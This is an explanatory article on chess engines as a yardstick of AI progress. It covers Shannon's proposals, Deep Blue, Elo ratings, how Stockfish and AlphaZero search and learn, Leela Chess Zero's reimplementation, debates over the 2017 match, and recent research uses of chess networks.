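# Chess engines as a measure of AI progress after AlphaZero

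## How chess became a test of AI and how engine strength is rated

A chess engine is a computer program that chooses chess moves. For most of the second half of the twentieth century, many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers took the strength of these programs as a sign of their field's progress. The best-known engine result since then is AlphaZero's 2017 win over Stockfish, the leading engine. AlphaZero, built by Google's laboratory DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself. Stockfish, an open-source program maintained by volunteers, has since gone back to winning nearly every competition. People disagree about what such results show about AI, and much of the disagreement goes back to why researchers chose chess and what a chess rating measures.

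### Why researchers chose chess

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) conceded that the problem was perhaps "of no practical importance", but he hoped that solving it would help with harder ones, such as translating between languages, routing telephone calls and logical deduction. He chose chess because its rules and goal are exact, it is neither trivial nor too difficult, and its board of separate squares suits a digital machine. He also argued that, because people generally believed good chess requires thinking, a machine that played well would force them either to accept that machines can think or to narrow their definition of thinking.

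Skill at chess had long been seen as a sign of general intelligence, as the historian Nathan Ensmenger recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011). The AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued that whoever built a successful chess machine would have got to the heart of human thought. Chess also had a notation that computers could read, a huge stock of recorded games, and numerical ratings for players. The same rating scale could measure the progress of machines, according to an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who had to justify the expensive computer time he was spending on the game, made a lasting comparison when he called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly in which geneticists studied inheritance.

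Shannon had sketched two ways for a program to look ahead. A "type A" program examines every line of play to a fixed depth, while a "type B" program picks out a few promising moves and follows those, more or less as people do. He preferred type B and expected type A to be slow and weak, but type A prevailed. According to Ensmenger, it was easy to write, tolerated programming errors, and got stronger with every faster computer, without any new ideas. After Chess 4.0 used type A search to win the main American computer championship in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned type B.

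### Deep Blue and three meanings of progress

*Silicon Champions of the Game* (Peterson, 1997) reported that IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to win a match against a reigning world champion when it beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. Engines kept improving for decades afterwards. Kasparov later wrote that the window for contests between people and machines "slammed shut forever" soon after his defeat, and that a chess app on a phone can now be stronger than Deep Blue. In August 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then the fifth-highest-rated player in the world, played four games against Stockfish. He could consult an older engine in two of them, and Stockfish started a pawn down in the other two. Stockfish won each pair of games by 1.5 to 0.5.

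John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought Deep Blue's play showed how little the field understood about intelligence. In *AI as Sport*, a book review published in Science the month after the 1997 match, he complained that this level of play took many millions of times as much computing as a human player does. Early programs had discarded unpromising moves without examining them, and one Soviet program could carry over its rejection of a bad move to similar positions. Programmers dropped both ideas because raw speed won more games. McCarthy compared this to geneticists having spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing.

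McCarthy illustrated the point with an imaginary board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. Human players would do almost as well as on the normal board, since they divide a position into regions and think about each in turn. Programs like Deep Blue would face so many legal moves that they could no longer search deeply. McCarthy wanted tournaments with severe limits on computation, such as one second per move on a single model of computer. Ten years later, *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) stated the general principle that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to match people, its designers do not yet understand how to do the task efficiently.

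Ensmenger's verdict on the whole enterprise is harsher still. "Computers got much better at chess," he writes, "but increasingly no one much cared."

These complaints can be valid even though engines improved enormously, because "progress" in computer chess can mean at least three things. Stronger play means scoring more points against the same opposition, which a faster computer is enough to achieve. Better methods means getting more strength from the same amount of computation, or the same strength with less hand-tuning by experts. More general AI means that the method, or the finished program, can do something outside chess.

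Deep Blue was clearly an advance in playing strength. McCarthy objected that this strength had come at the expense of better methods, which is too harsh if decades of refinement in search count as method, but fair about how much the machine owed to its hardware. Deep Blue did very little to make AI more general. The AlphaZero team, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), wrote in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that none of the engines in the line down to Stockfish could be applied to other problems without significant human effort. Their own algorithm learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with nearly the same settings. Even this generality was partial, since the team trained a separate network for each game and only the learning procedure carried over.

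By 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero was playing Go at a superhuman level after learning from its own games. Nobody had programmed it to divide the board into regions as people do, which McCarthy had thought was necessary for a program to play well. His mistake shows that a critic can be right that a field has neglected better methods and still guess wrong about what those methods will be.

### The parts of an engine

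In principle, a program could play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards. Shannon estimated how many lines that would involve. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and 40 such pairs of moves give 10^120 lines. A machine that checked a million lines a second would not finish in the lifetime of the universe. An engine therefore looks ahead part of the way and estimates the rest.

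The estimate comes from the evaluation function, the part of an engine that scores a position without looking further ahead. Shannon's example counted 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracted half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, added a tenth of a point for each legal move available, and then subtracted the opponent's total, calculated the same way. If White has a rook where Black has a knight (+2), but also has two more isolated pawns than Black (−1) and ten fewer legal moves (−1), the position comes out level. Programmers wrote more elaborate formulas of this kind for more than half a century. The leading engines now use neural networks to score positions.

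A chess program looks ahead by searching through possible moves and replies. In Shannon's simplest example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions and assumes that Black will pick whichever reply is worst for White. This makes White's moves worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. This procedure is called minimax. Alpha-beta search makes the same choice with less work. Once the program knows that one move guarantees +1 and that Black can answer another with a position worth −7, it can skip Black's remaining replies to that second move. Scores are unreliable in the middle of an exchange, when one side may be a queen up only until the recapture, so engines keep searching until the captures are over before evaluating the position.

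Engines support their search with three stores of information. A hash table keeps the results for positions the engine has already examined, which saves work because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. An opening book is a list of prepared first moves. A tablebase is a database that gives the result with perfect play for every position with few pieces. Shannon dismissed a complete dictionary of chess positions as impractical because it would need around 10^43 entries, but engines today can consult tablebases for positions with up to seven pieces, including kings.

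The time control sets how long each side may think. A time control of 120+12 gives each side two hours for the game plus 12 seconds for each move. An engine with more time or a faster processor searches deeper and usually plays better, so any result between two engines is specific to the time control and hardware used.

### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised around 1960. It works on differences. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

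E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For a player rated 100 points above the opponent, the exponent is −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.562. E is then 1/1.562, or 0.64. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should score about 64 points and the weaker one 36. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a printed table instead of the formula. The table gives an expected score of 0.64 for any gap from 99 to 106 points. An older page of its handbook, *Some comments on the Rating system*, gives the formula as a close approximation to such a table.

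Ratings change when results differ from expectation. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E) points, where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is a constant that FIDE sets at 10 for players who have reached 2400. Such a player with an expected score of 0.64 gains 3.6 points for a win, loses 1.4 for a draw, and loses 6.4 for a defeat.

FIDE calls its rating scale arbitrary, and only differences between players in the same pool are meaningful. The engine testers at CCRL rate Stockfish at about 3650, and the highest FIDE rating any human has held is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The difference between these ratings doesn't give an exact measure of the gap in strength, because the two lists are based on separate sets of games.

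A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, so E is an average score, not the chance of winning. A player who wins 64 of 100 games and loses 36 scores 64 points. So does a player who wins 28 and draws 72, as AlphaZero did against Stockfish in 2017. The formula gives a rating gap of 100 points in both cases.

Frequent draws therefore narrow the gaps between ratings. If two engines draw a share d of their games, the better one can score at most 1 − d/2, even if it wins all the others. With 72% draws, the largest rating gap a match can show is about 100 points. With 90% draws it is about 35, and with 98% about 7. Silver and colleagues noted this effect when they compared their chess ratings with those for shogi and Go. It may reflect a hard limit. Shannon pointed out that if the starting position is a draw, as master games suggest, then every game between perfect players ends in a draw, and an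 engine close to perfection could not pull far ahead of another that was nearly as close. A small gap at the top of a list may thus mean that two engines are about equally good, or that one is better but has few chances to win.

### Championships and rating lists

Three bodies produce most of the results that people cite. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which began in 2010, runs long games on powerful hardware and decides each main season by a 100-game match called the Superfinal. Stockfish has won every Superfinal since mid-2020. Its usual opponent has been Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, but in the season that ended in April 2026 it was a newer engine, Reckless. Chess.com runs the Computer Chess Championship (CCC) at faster time controls, some as short as one minute per side plus one second per move. Stockfish has won all the main CCC events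 since late 2020.

Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) is a volunteer project whose testers play engines against one another all year and publish the ratings, without naming a champion. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Banks (2026) thanks six active testers. Because the testers' computers differ, the group adjusts its two main time controls (40 moves in 15 minutes, and two minutes plus one second per move) to the speed of one reference processor.

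CCRL also keeps separate lists for chess variants with shuffled starting positions, which show how close the leading engines can be. On one list, Stockfish 18 was rated 3829 and Reckless 3822, each with a margin of error of 5 points after more than 6,700 games. A seven-point gap predicts that the higher-rated engine will score 51%. On a list for a different kind of shuffle, Reckless led by eight points, with margins of error of 8 and 9 points. Banks strongly advises readers to look at other groups' lists too.

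## How Stockfish and AlphaZero chose their moves in 2017

Like the programs Shannon had sketched, Stockfish and AlphaZero both looked ahead from the current position and scored the positions they reached. Stockfish's developers had written its scoring rules and search shortcuts and refined them over nine years. AlphaZero scored positions and chose which lines to follow using a neural network, which had learned to do both from games AlphaZero played against itself.

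### Stockfish 8

AlphaZero played its first match against Stockfish 8, released in November 2016. In the forum thread *Stockfish 8 official* (2016), the developer Marco Costalba announced that exactly the same version would play in that season's TCEC Superfinal, which it won.

Its evaluation function was a much longer version of Shannon's formula. In the notation of Silver and colleagues, the score of a position s is

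v(s, w) = φ(s)ᵀw.

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the position's features and w is a list of weights. The engine multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. The features included material, the square each piece stood on, mobility, trapped pieces, pawn structure, king safety, outposts (squares from which enemy pawns cannot drive a piece away) and possession of both bishops. The developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

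According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Stockfish kept its scores in steps of about 1/256 of a pawn and "tapered" them, blending a middlegame value with an endgame value as pieces left the board. A king in the centre is in danger while the queens are on the board, but useful once most of the pieces have gone. If a central king counted as −1.0 in the middlegame and +0.3 in the endgame, it would count as −0.35 halfway between.

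Stockfish applied this formula only to quiet positions. At the end of each line, it first played out any remaining captures in a short extra search called a quiescence search.

Stockfish carried the scores back to the current position by minimax with alpha-beta pruning. For example, suppose White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The engine starts with A and finds that Black's replies lead to +0.3 and +0.8. Black would choose the first, so A is worth +0.3. The first reply it checks after B leads to −0.5, which is already worse for White than A, so the engine drops B without checking Black's other reply.

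If the engine had started with B, it would have had to evaluate all four positions, because neither of Black's replies to A is bad enough for White that the engine could rule A out. The order in which an engine tries moves therefore greatly affects how many positions it must evaluate. With 30 legal moves at every turn, a search two moves deep for each side ends in 810,000 positions. Alpha-beta search can get the same answer from as few as 1,799 of them if it always tries the best move first.

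Stockfish estimated which moves were best and examined those first. It searched one step deep, then two, then three, using each search to order the moves for the next. It also gave priority to captures of valuable pieces by less valuable ones, and to moves that had worked well elsewhere in the search tree.

Alpha-beta pruning never changes the engine's choice of move, but Stockfish also used shortcuts that could. With late move reductions, it searched moves far down the list less deeply than those at the top. Null-move pruning let one side pass its turn. If that side's position was still too good for the opponent to have allowed, the engine abandoned the line. This method assumes that the best move is at least as good as passing, which is false in zugzwang, where any move makes the position worse. Stockfish therefore switched it off in endings where zugzwang was likely. Futility pruning skipped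 moves that could not make up a large deficit. Stockfish also searched deeper than usual when a player gave check or had only one sensible move.

Stockfish descended from Shannon's type A programs, but programmers had made it highly selective by adding rules based on chess knowledge, one at a time. It examined most moves only briefly. AlphaZero's designers wanted their program to learn for itself which moves to examine closely.

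### AlphaZero's network

Programmers had tried neural networks in chess before AlphaZero. NeuroChess won 13% of its games against GnuChess, a free engine, in a test with very shallow searches. Giraffe, a master's project by Matthew Lai, who later joined the AlphaZero team, played at roughly the level of an international master. These programs put a learned evaluation function inside an alpha-beta search, and Silver and colleagues note that none could compete with much faster handcrafted functions. AlphaZero combined a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), although earlier chess programs that used MCTS had also been much weaker than alpha-beta engines.

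AlphaZero's network took in the position as 119 grids, each the size of the board. The current position and each of the seven before it had one grid for each type of piece on each side, plus two that recorded repetitions. Seven more grids held the side to move, the move count, castling rights and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move.

AlphaZero's network had two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy assigned a probability to each of 4,672 ways to move a piece on the board. AlphaZero set the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescaled the rest. The value estimated the game's result for the side to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A value of 0.10 corresponds to an expected score of 0.55 on the 0-to-1 scale used for Elo ratings.

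DeepMind had tested putting both outputs in one network when it built AlphaGo Zero, the Go program on which AlphaZero was based. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compared several networks trained on the same set of games. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves than two separate ones, but it made the program about 600 Elo points stronger. Part of the gain came from speed, but the researchers attributed more of it to the network having to find a description of the position that served both tasks.

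### How AlphaZero searched

Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) challenged the established view among games researchers when it appeared in 2006. Minimax tries to overlook nothing, whereas MCTS samples moves and deliberately leaves some out. Early versions judged a position by playing random games from it to the end, which is why the method is called "Monte Carlo". AlphaZero replaced the random games with its neural network's estimate of the position's value.

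The search builds a tree, starting from the current position, by repeating three steps:

1. It follows moves down the tree, choosing one at each position by a fixed rule, until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated.
2. It adds that position to the tree and runs the network on it once, which gives a value for the position and a probability for each move from it.
3. It goes back up the line, adds one to the visit count of every move on the way, and updates each move's average value. The sign flips at each level, because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

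The rule in the first step picks the move with the highest

Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value of the positions found so far after the move. P is the probability the policy assigned to the move, n is the number of visits to it, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from the same position. The constant c sets the weight given to exploration. *Alphazero news* (2018), a forum thread in which Lai posted DeepMind's published settings, gives c a starting value of 1.25.

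For example, in a position with N = 100 visits and c = 1.5, move A might have a prior probability of 0.5, 60 visits and an average value of 0.10. Its score is 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.5 × 10/61, or about 0.22. Move B has a prior probability of 0.05, 4 visits and an average value of 0.15, so it scores 0.15 + 1.5 × 0.05 × 10/5 = 0.30. The search explores B next unless one of the moves that received the other 36 visits scores higher.

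If B's next evaluation is −0.35, its average over five visits drops to 0.05 and its score to about 0.18, so A is ahead again. If the evaluation is 0.15, B still scores about 0.28 and gets another visit. A move that the policy rated as unlikely can therefore get most of the search's visits, but only if its evaluations stay good.

When time runs out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. In the example, that is still A. B has a higher average, but it comes from only four visits, which is little evidence. The balance of visits can shift late in a search. Silver and colleagues traced a million simulations from one position in a game against Stockfish. AlphaZero examined pushing its c-pawn but finally pushed its d-pawn.

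Averaging evaluations matters because a neural network is sometimes badly wrong. Suppose White has 30 moves that all lead to equal positions, and the network wrongly gives one of them +0.9. Minimax uses the highest score, so it rates White as nearly winning. An average over all 30 gives +0.03. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was why MCTS worked well with a network whose errors would have spoiled an alpha-beta search. In practice, MCTS concentrates its visits on the better moves, so the average approaches the value of the best line as the search continues.

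AlphaZero's search may not examine a strong reply in time if the policy gives it a very low probability. Even when it does, a single bad result hardly changes an average that already includes thousands of others, whereas Stockfish's alpha-beta search rejects a move as soon as it finds a refutation.

AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish 60 million, according to Silver, Hubert and colleagues in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018). The 2017 preprint gave 80,000 and 70 million. Lai wrote in *Alphazero news* that he believed the older figures came from the starting position, while the newer ones covered all the moves in the games.

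Silver and colleagues called AlphaZero's more selective search "arguably a more humanlike approach" and linked it to Shannon's original proposal. McCarthy had wanted programs that played well with little computation, but AlphaZero used a lot. It searched a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish but did far more arithmetic on each one. A network of the size described for AlphaGo Zero, with 20 blocks of layers, needs about 1.4 billion multiplications to evaluate one chess position, or more than 80 trillion a second at AlphaZero's speed of 60,000 positions a second. Stockfish searched 60 million positions a second on 44 processor cores, which left each core roughly 2,000 clock cycles per position.

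### Learning from its own games

AlphaZero's network began with random weights, so its first games were close to random. For each move in these games, the program ran 800 simulations, which took about 40 milliseconds. It then chose a move at random, in proportion to how often the simulations had visited it, so a move with 60 of 100 visits had a 60% chance. According to the settings Lai posted, it did this for the first 30 moves of a game and mixed random noise into a quarter of the policy at the start of each search. Without some randomness, it would have kept repeating the same few games.

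The finished games supplied the training data. For each position, the program kept the share of visits that each move had received and the final result. Training then adjusted the network to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The symbols have these meanings:

- z is the result of the game for the player to move: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.
- v is the value that the network predicted for the position.
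- π is the list of visit shares from the search, and p is the list of probabilities from the network's policy. The term πᵀ log p multiplies each visit share by the logarithm of the matching probability and adds up the results.
- θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares.
- c is a small constant, 0.0001 in the published settings, which discourages the network from relying on very large numbers. It has nothing to do with the c in the move-selection rule.

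In the position from the search example, the network assigned probabilities of 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45 to move A, move B and all other moves combined, and the search gave them visit shares of 0.60, 0.04 and 0.36. The policy term is about 0.823. It would be lowest, at about 0.803, if the probabilities matched the visit shares, so training moves the probabilities toward those shares. If the player to move went on to win and the network had predicted a value of 0.10, the value term is (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81, and training raises the prediction.

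The program improves because the search usually picks better moves than the policy does on its own. Training the network to imitate the search makes the next search better, which gives the network better moves to imitate. The gap in strength between the search and the policy alone can be very large. In Go, Silver and colleagues rated the trained AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with its search, but at 3,055 when it played the move its policy gave the highest probability.

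AlphaZero's training cycle was simpler than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaZero always generated games with its latest network, while AlphaGo Zero switched to a new network only after that network had beaten the current best one by a set margin. AlphaGo Zero predicted the probability of winning, which is enough in Go, but many chess games end in draws, so AlphaZero predicted the expected result instead.

AlphaZero trained on chess for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, which took about nine hours. It played its training games on 5,000 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks, and Silver and colleagues report training the network on another 16 of a newer type. The preprint put the number of games at 44 million, or more than 1,300 per second. AlphaZero's rating, measured in games at one second per move, passed Stockfish's after four hours.

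AlphaZero's famous nine-hour training time mostly reflects how many chips DeepMind could run at once. A single TPU would have needed about five years to play the same games.

### What was general about AlphaZero

DeepMind used the same learning procedure, search and type of network for chess, shogi and Go, and reused the search settings it had tuned for AlphaGo Zero. The type of network suited Go best, because a pattern of stones means much the same anywhere on the board. In chess, a pawn can advance two squares only from its starting row, and a queen can affect the far side of the board in one move. This weaker fit makes AlphaZero's success at chess stronger evidence that its method was general.

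The two settings that did vary were the schedule for how quickly the network changed during training and the amount of random noise in the search, which DeepMind scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game. The noise setting may matter more than it seems to, since *Hyperparameter Choice as Search Bias* found that choosing it well considerably improved how AlphaZero-style programs played the simpler game Connect 4. Still, anyone can estimate the typical number of legal moves without knowing how to play well, so scaling the noise this way gave AlphaZero a much smaller hint than a table of piece values would have.

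AlphaZero still needed a separate network for each game. The chess network could not produce a shogi move because its output covered 4,672 moves on an 8-by-8 board, while shogi needed 11,259 on a 9-by-9 board.

DeepMind also supplied the complete rules. AlphaZero used them to list the legal moves, work out the exact position after each one, and recognise the end of a game. The rules also shaped the grids that described castling and repetition, and very long games counted as draws. DeepMind did not tell the program that a queen is worth more than a knight. In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the full results, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) claimed that the method could potentially master any game of perfect information, meaning one where nothing is hidden from either player. That is a large class, but most practical problems fall outside it.

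### How Leela rebuilt AlphaZero

DeepMind published AlphaZero's method but did not release the program. Lai wrote in *Alphazero news* that releasing it would take a lot of work, because it depended heavily on Google's systems, and would add little scientific value. Other people could follow the papers, but few had thousands of TPUs. According to the Leela Chess Zero (2018) blog, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote the chess engine Sjeng, estimated that his powerful computer would need about 1,700 years to generate as many games as DeepMind had. He responded by starting Leela Zero, a Go project in which volunteers shared the work.

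Gary Linscott, who co-wrote Stockfish and set up the framework its developers used to test changes, adapted Leela Zero's code to chess. The new program, Leela Chess Zero, used board representation and legal move generation code that came from Stockfish, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. This code encodes the rules of chess but not how to play well, so Leela still had to learn that from its own games.

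Linscott presented lczero on a computer chess forum in January 2018, in a post titled *Announcing lczero*. His first network was much smaller than AlphaZero's, with 5 blocks of layers instead of 20, and his desktop computer could evaluate about 2,000 positions a second with it. As a first test, he had the program play 160 games against itself overnight and trained the network on them. The new network then beat one with random weights by 31 wins to 3, with 66 draws, which is a score of 64% or an Elo difference of about 100 points. This showed that the code could learn, but gave very little evidence of how strong the program might become.

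An early training game showed the weakness of this kind of search. White moved its king out to the third row, and a pawn checkmated it on move eight. When another forum member asked how the program could miss a mate in one, Linscott replied that it could examine only 800 positions per move and might never look at a move the network rated as unlikely.

Volunteers' computers then played the training games in place of DeepMind's TPUs. They fetched the latest network from a central server, played games with it and sent the games back for training. The Leela Chess Zero blog encouraged even people with slow machines to join, since 1,000 of them playing 100 games a day would produce 100,000 games a day. At that rate, it would take 440 days to match the 44 million games of DeepMind's nine-hour run. Alexander Lyashuk and others soon rewrote the engine to run faster and called it Lc0. It kept the network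 in a separate file, so users could switch networks without changing the program.

*Leela Chess Zero* (Silver, 2018) put the engine's strength at 2700 on good hardware in April 2018, about two months into its training. That is the level of an elite human player but far below the best engines. The same month, Leela entered the lowest division of TCEC and won one of its 28 games, when its opponent crashed.

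The project was also working from an incomplete description of AlphaZero. DeepMind's full paper, published in December 2018, filled in several gaps, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December* (2019) describes the two weeks of experiments that followed. The developers concluded that "AlphaZero parameters are good" and that the settings for random moves in training games were the main reason for Leela's poor endgames. Another difference concerned moves the search had not yet visited, which have no average value to put into the selection rule. The blog reports that AlphaZero treated such a move as losing, while Leela had been estimating its value from the position before it. A later guide, Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, says AlphaZero used the value of a draw instead.

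Leela started from AlphaZero's design, but its network now gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, where AlphaZero's gave a single value. An AlphaZero value of 0 could mean a dead draw or a position that either side might win, and Leela's three numbers distinguish between them. Leela has also switched to a different type of network from AlphaZero's.

Leela was not an exact copy of AlphaZero, so its results cannot confirm every number in DeepMind's papers. They do show that the method worked outside DeepMind, with public code and ordinary computers. Two TCEC seasons after winning only one game in the lowest division, Leela reached the Superfinal and lost to Stockfish 50.5 to 49.5.

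## Three views of what engine results say about AI progress

After AlphaZero beat Stockfish, some people concluded that chess was no longer useful as a measure of AI. Others objected that a match between two engines cannot show which method is better, because the engines differ in too many other ways. Researchers have since used chess for narrower purposes, such as measuring the effect of a single change to a neural network, and many find that it works very well for this.

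### Chess has served its purpose

Murray Campbell, who helped build Deep Blue at IBM, told Popular Science, in *When it comes to board games, humans don't stand a chance*, that researchers took up games as a constrained setting where they could make progress before moving on to more complex tasks, never for their own sake. According to Scientific American's *"Superhuman" AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games*, Campbell saw board games as a logical place to start because both players can see everything that matters, which makes the games easier to analyse than poker. On this reasoning, a game has served its purpose once programs play it extremely well with methods that carry over to other problems.

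By 2018 chess seemed to have reached that point. Machines had overtaken people in the 1990s, which left no human standard to aim for. Specialists kept improving engines for two decades without making them more general, and Silver and colleagues noted that Deep Blue and the Stockfish of 2016 had very similar architectures. A general algorithm that started with only the rules then overtook the specialised engines within hours. Another fifty rating points for either kind of engine would therefore seem to be weak evidence of progress in AI.

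Campbell made a similar argument in *Mastering board games*, a commentary published in Science alongside AlphaZero's full results. SiliconANGLE (2018) quotes him as saying the work had in effect "closed a multi-decade chapter in AI research", and Fortune (2018) quotes his advice that researchers "need to look to a new generation of games". One candidate was StarCraft II, a video game in which players see only part of the map and may make thousands of moves quickly. Quanta Magazine (2018) pointed out that StarCraft II, like chess, has a goal that is simple to state. A harder game would therefore leave out problems where nobody can say exactly what counts as success.

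Kasparov's editorial in the same issue of Science, *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* (2018), drew a different conclusion from much the same facts. He agreed that a generic algorithm had outclassed the best traditional program, and he recalled how dismayed AI researchers had been to learn that minimax and faster computers were enough to beat a world champion. But he thought chess was still useful as a "laboratory of cognition", even though machines now dominated it. AlphaZero interested him because it had produced its own chess knowledge, which people could study, and he thought the same approach might work in any field where a machine can generate knowledge virtually.

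Campbell's advice is about what AI researchers should attempt next. It doesn't show that chess results carry no information, since a problem can still be a useful measure of progress after it stops being a worthwhile goal. Anyone who claims the results carry no information also has to explain Stockfish's return to the top. If its titles since 2020 are mere refinement, then AlphaZero's margin of victory in 2017 can't have been what mattered either. AlphaZero was important to AI because it learned to play at that level from the rules alone, and it would have been nearly as important if it had only drawn the match.

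### A match compares whole systems

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the 2017 match a comparison of "apples to orangutans". In a statement that Doggers printed in full in *AlphaZero Chess*, he said the results by themselves were "not particularly meaningful", mainly because of the time control and Stockfish's settings. He added that AlphaZero could also have played better if DeepMind had put more work into it.

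His objection applies to engine matches in general. To credit a result to one cause, such as the search or the processor, an experimenter has to change that one and hold the others fixed. In AlphaZero's match, almost everything differed between the two programs, including the evaluation function, the search, the processors and the source of opening knowledge. The score showed that AlphaZero had won under those conditions, but not how much of the margin came from learning, Monte Carlo tree search or Google's chips.

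Opening knowledge is one example of why these causes are hard to separate. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who advised the makers of the engine Komodo, told Klein (*Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, 2017) that AlphaZero had effectively built its own opening book during training, so a fairer opponent would have had a good book too. Stockfish's book is a separate file that an experimenter can leave out, but AlphaZero's opening knowledge was part of its network and couldn't be removed without damaging the rest. A match without books therefore handicaps Stockfish, even though it sounds equal. Giving Stockfish a book brings in the work of the people who compiled it, so that match wouldn't be a pure test of two algorithms either.

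Jose Camacho-Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master, was more concerned with scientific standards. The Register's *Checkmate* quotes his view that "the experimental setting does not seem fair", and his complaint about which games DeepMind chose to publish. DeepMind had published ten games from the match with Stockfish, all AlphaZero wins, whereas scientific papers usually include examples of a system's weaknesses so that other researchers can understand it. DeepMind had also released no code, so outsiders couldn't look for the weaknesses themselves. Leela later resolved part of this complaint, because it was a similar program that anyone could examine.

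In its later matches, DeepMind gave Stockfish a more usual time control and ran each program on the hardware it was designed for, as Silver and colleagues explain. This is a sensible way to find out which system is stronger, but the score still depends on the quality of both the program and the chips that suit it.

These critics all thought that AlphaZero had achieved something. Hikaru Nakamura, who called the match "dishonest", expected AlphaZero to win a fairer one by a smaller margin. Romstad complained about the difference between the two machines but also called it "the most exciting thing about this", because two completely unlike machines could now play superhuman chess. The Stockfish contributor Daylen Yang told Scientific American that AlphaZero showed a program could learn chess knowledge automatically, "at least if you have Google's 5,000 TPUs". One success is enough to prove that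 a program can learn superhuman chess from the rules, whether or not the hardware was equal. But showing that this way of building an engine is better than another requires a controlled comparison, which the 2017 match did not provide.

### Chess still measures narrower gains

Engine developers routinely make controlled comparisons. They play an engine with one change against the same engine without it, on the same hardware, until they can tell from the score whether the change helped. The Stockfish project tests more than 10,000 possible improvements a year this way, according to *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). A chess game has a definite result and takes little computation, so developers can collect enough games to detect small effects.

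Monroe and colleagues used a similar approach to test a new network design, Chessformer. It is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and its inputs are the 64 squares of the board, each of which can draw information from every other. A transformer needs a way to represent how its inputs are related, and the usual methods rely on the distance between them. Distance is a poor guide in chess, where a bishop can travel between opposite corners of the board in one move, so they had the network work out from each board position how strongly the squares should affect one another.

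To measure the benefit of this, they trained small networks on the same collection of Leela's games and varied how the networks represented the relations between squares. The new method gained 83 Elo points over a basic one that gave each square its own learned label. A network about 60% as large could match the basic version by using the new method, with a similar saving in computation. In the paper's main tournament, which also had 200 games between each pair of players, most ratings had margins of error of about 36 points either way. By that standard, a gain of 83 points is too large to be due to chance, but a gain of 20 points could be.

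In these tests, the networks chose moves without search. The full design also made Leela more than 100 points stronger when it used search. Both figures measure better methods in the sense McCarthy cared about, but they don't show that the idea would help outside chess.

### Chess as a laboratory

Some researchers now use chess for goals other than building a stronger player. Monroe and colleagues trained another set of networks, Maia-3, to predict the moves people make. The networks learned from fast games on the website Lichess and received both players' ratings as well as the position. On 884,049 test positions, the largest network predicted the human move 57.1% of the time. The previous best system reached 55.9%, using a search and more than four times as many parameters.

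Stronger play would not help a network predict human moves if it led the network to avoid the mistakes people make. Predictions also improved when the network could see the seven previous positions. A perfect player would have little use for most of that history, but people follow plans and have habits, so their earlier moves give clues to the next one.

Other researchers study what happens inside the networks. Leela's policy network plays well even without a search, and Jenner and colleagues found evidence in 2024 that it had learned to look ahead internally. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended their experiments. Each experiment used a puzzle with a single winning line and an altered copy in which moving or removing a piece had spoiled the solution. Cruz ran the network on both, then reran it on the original puzzle with the internal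 values for one square replaced by those from the altered copy. If the probability of the winning move fell sharply, the network must have been using information stored at that square.

The important squares included some where the player's pieces would land later in the winning line. Jenner's team had shown this for the player's second move. Cruz found similar effects for the player's third move and weaker ones for the fourth. In puzzles with two lines of about equal strength, interfering with a later square in one line often made the network favour the other. Cruz could not determine whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

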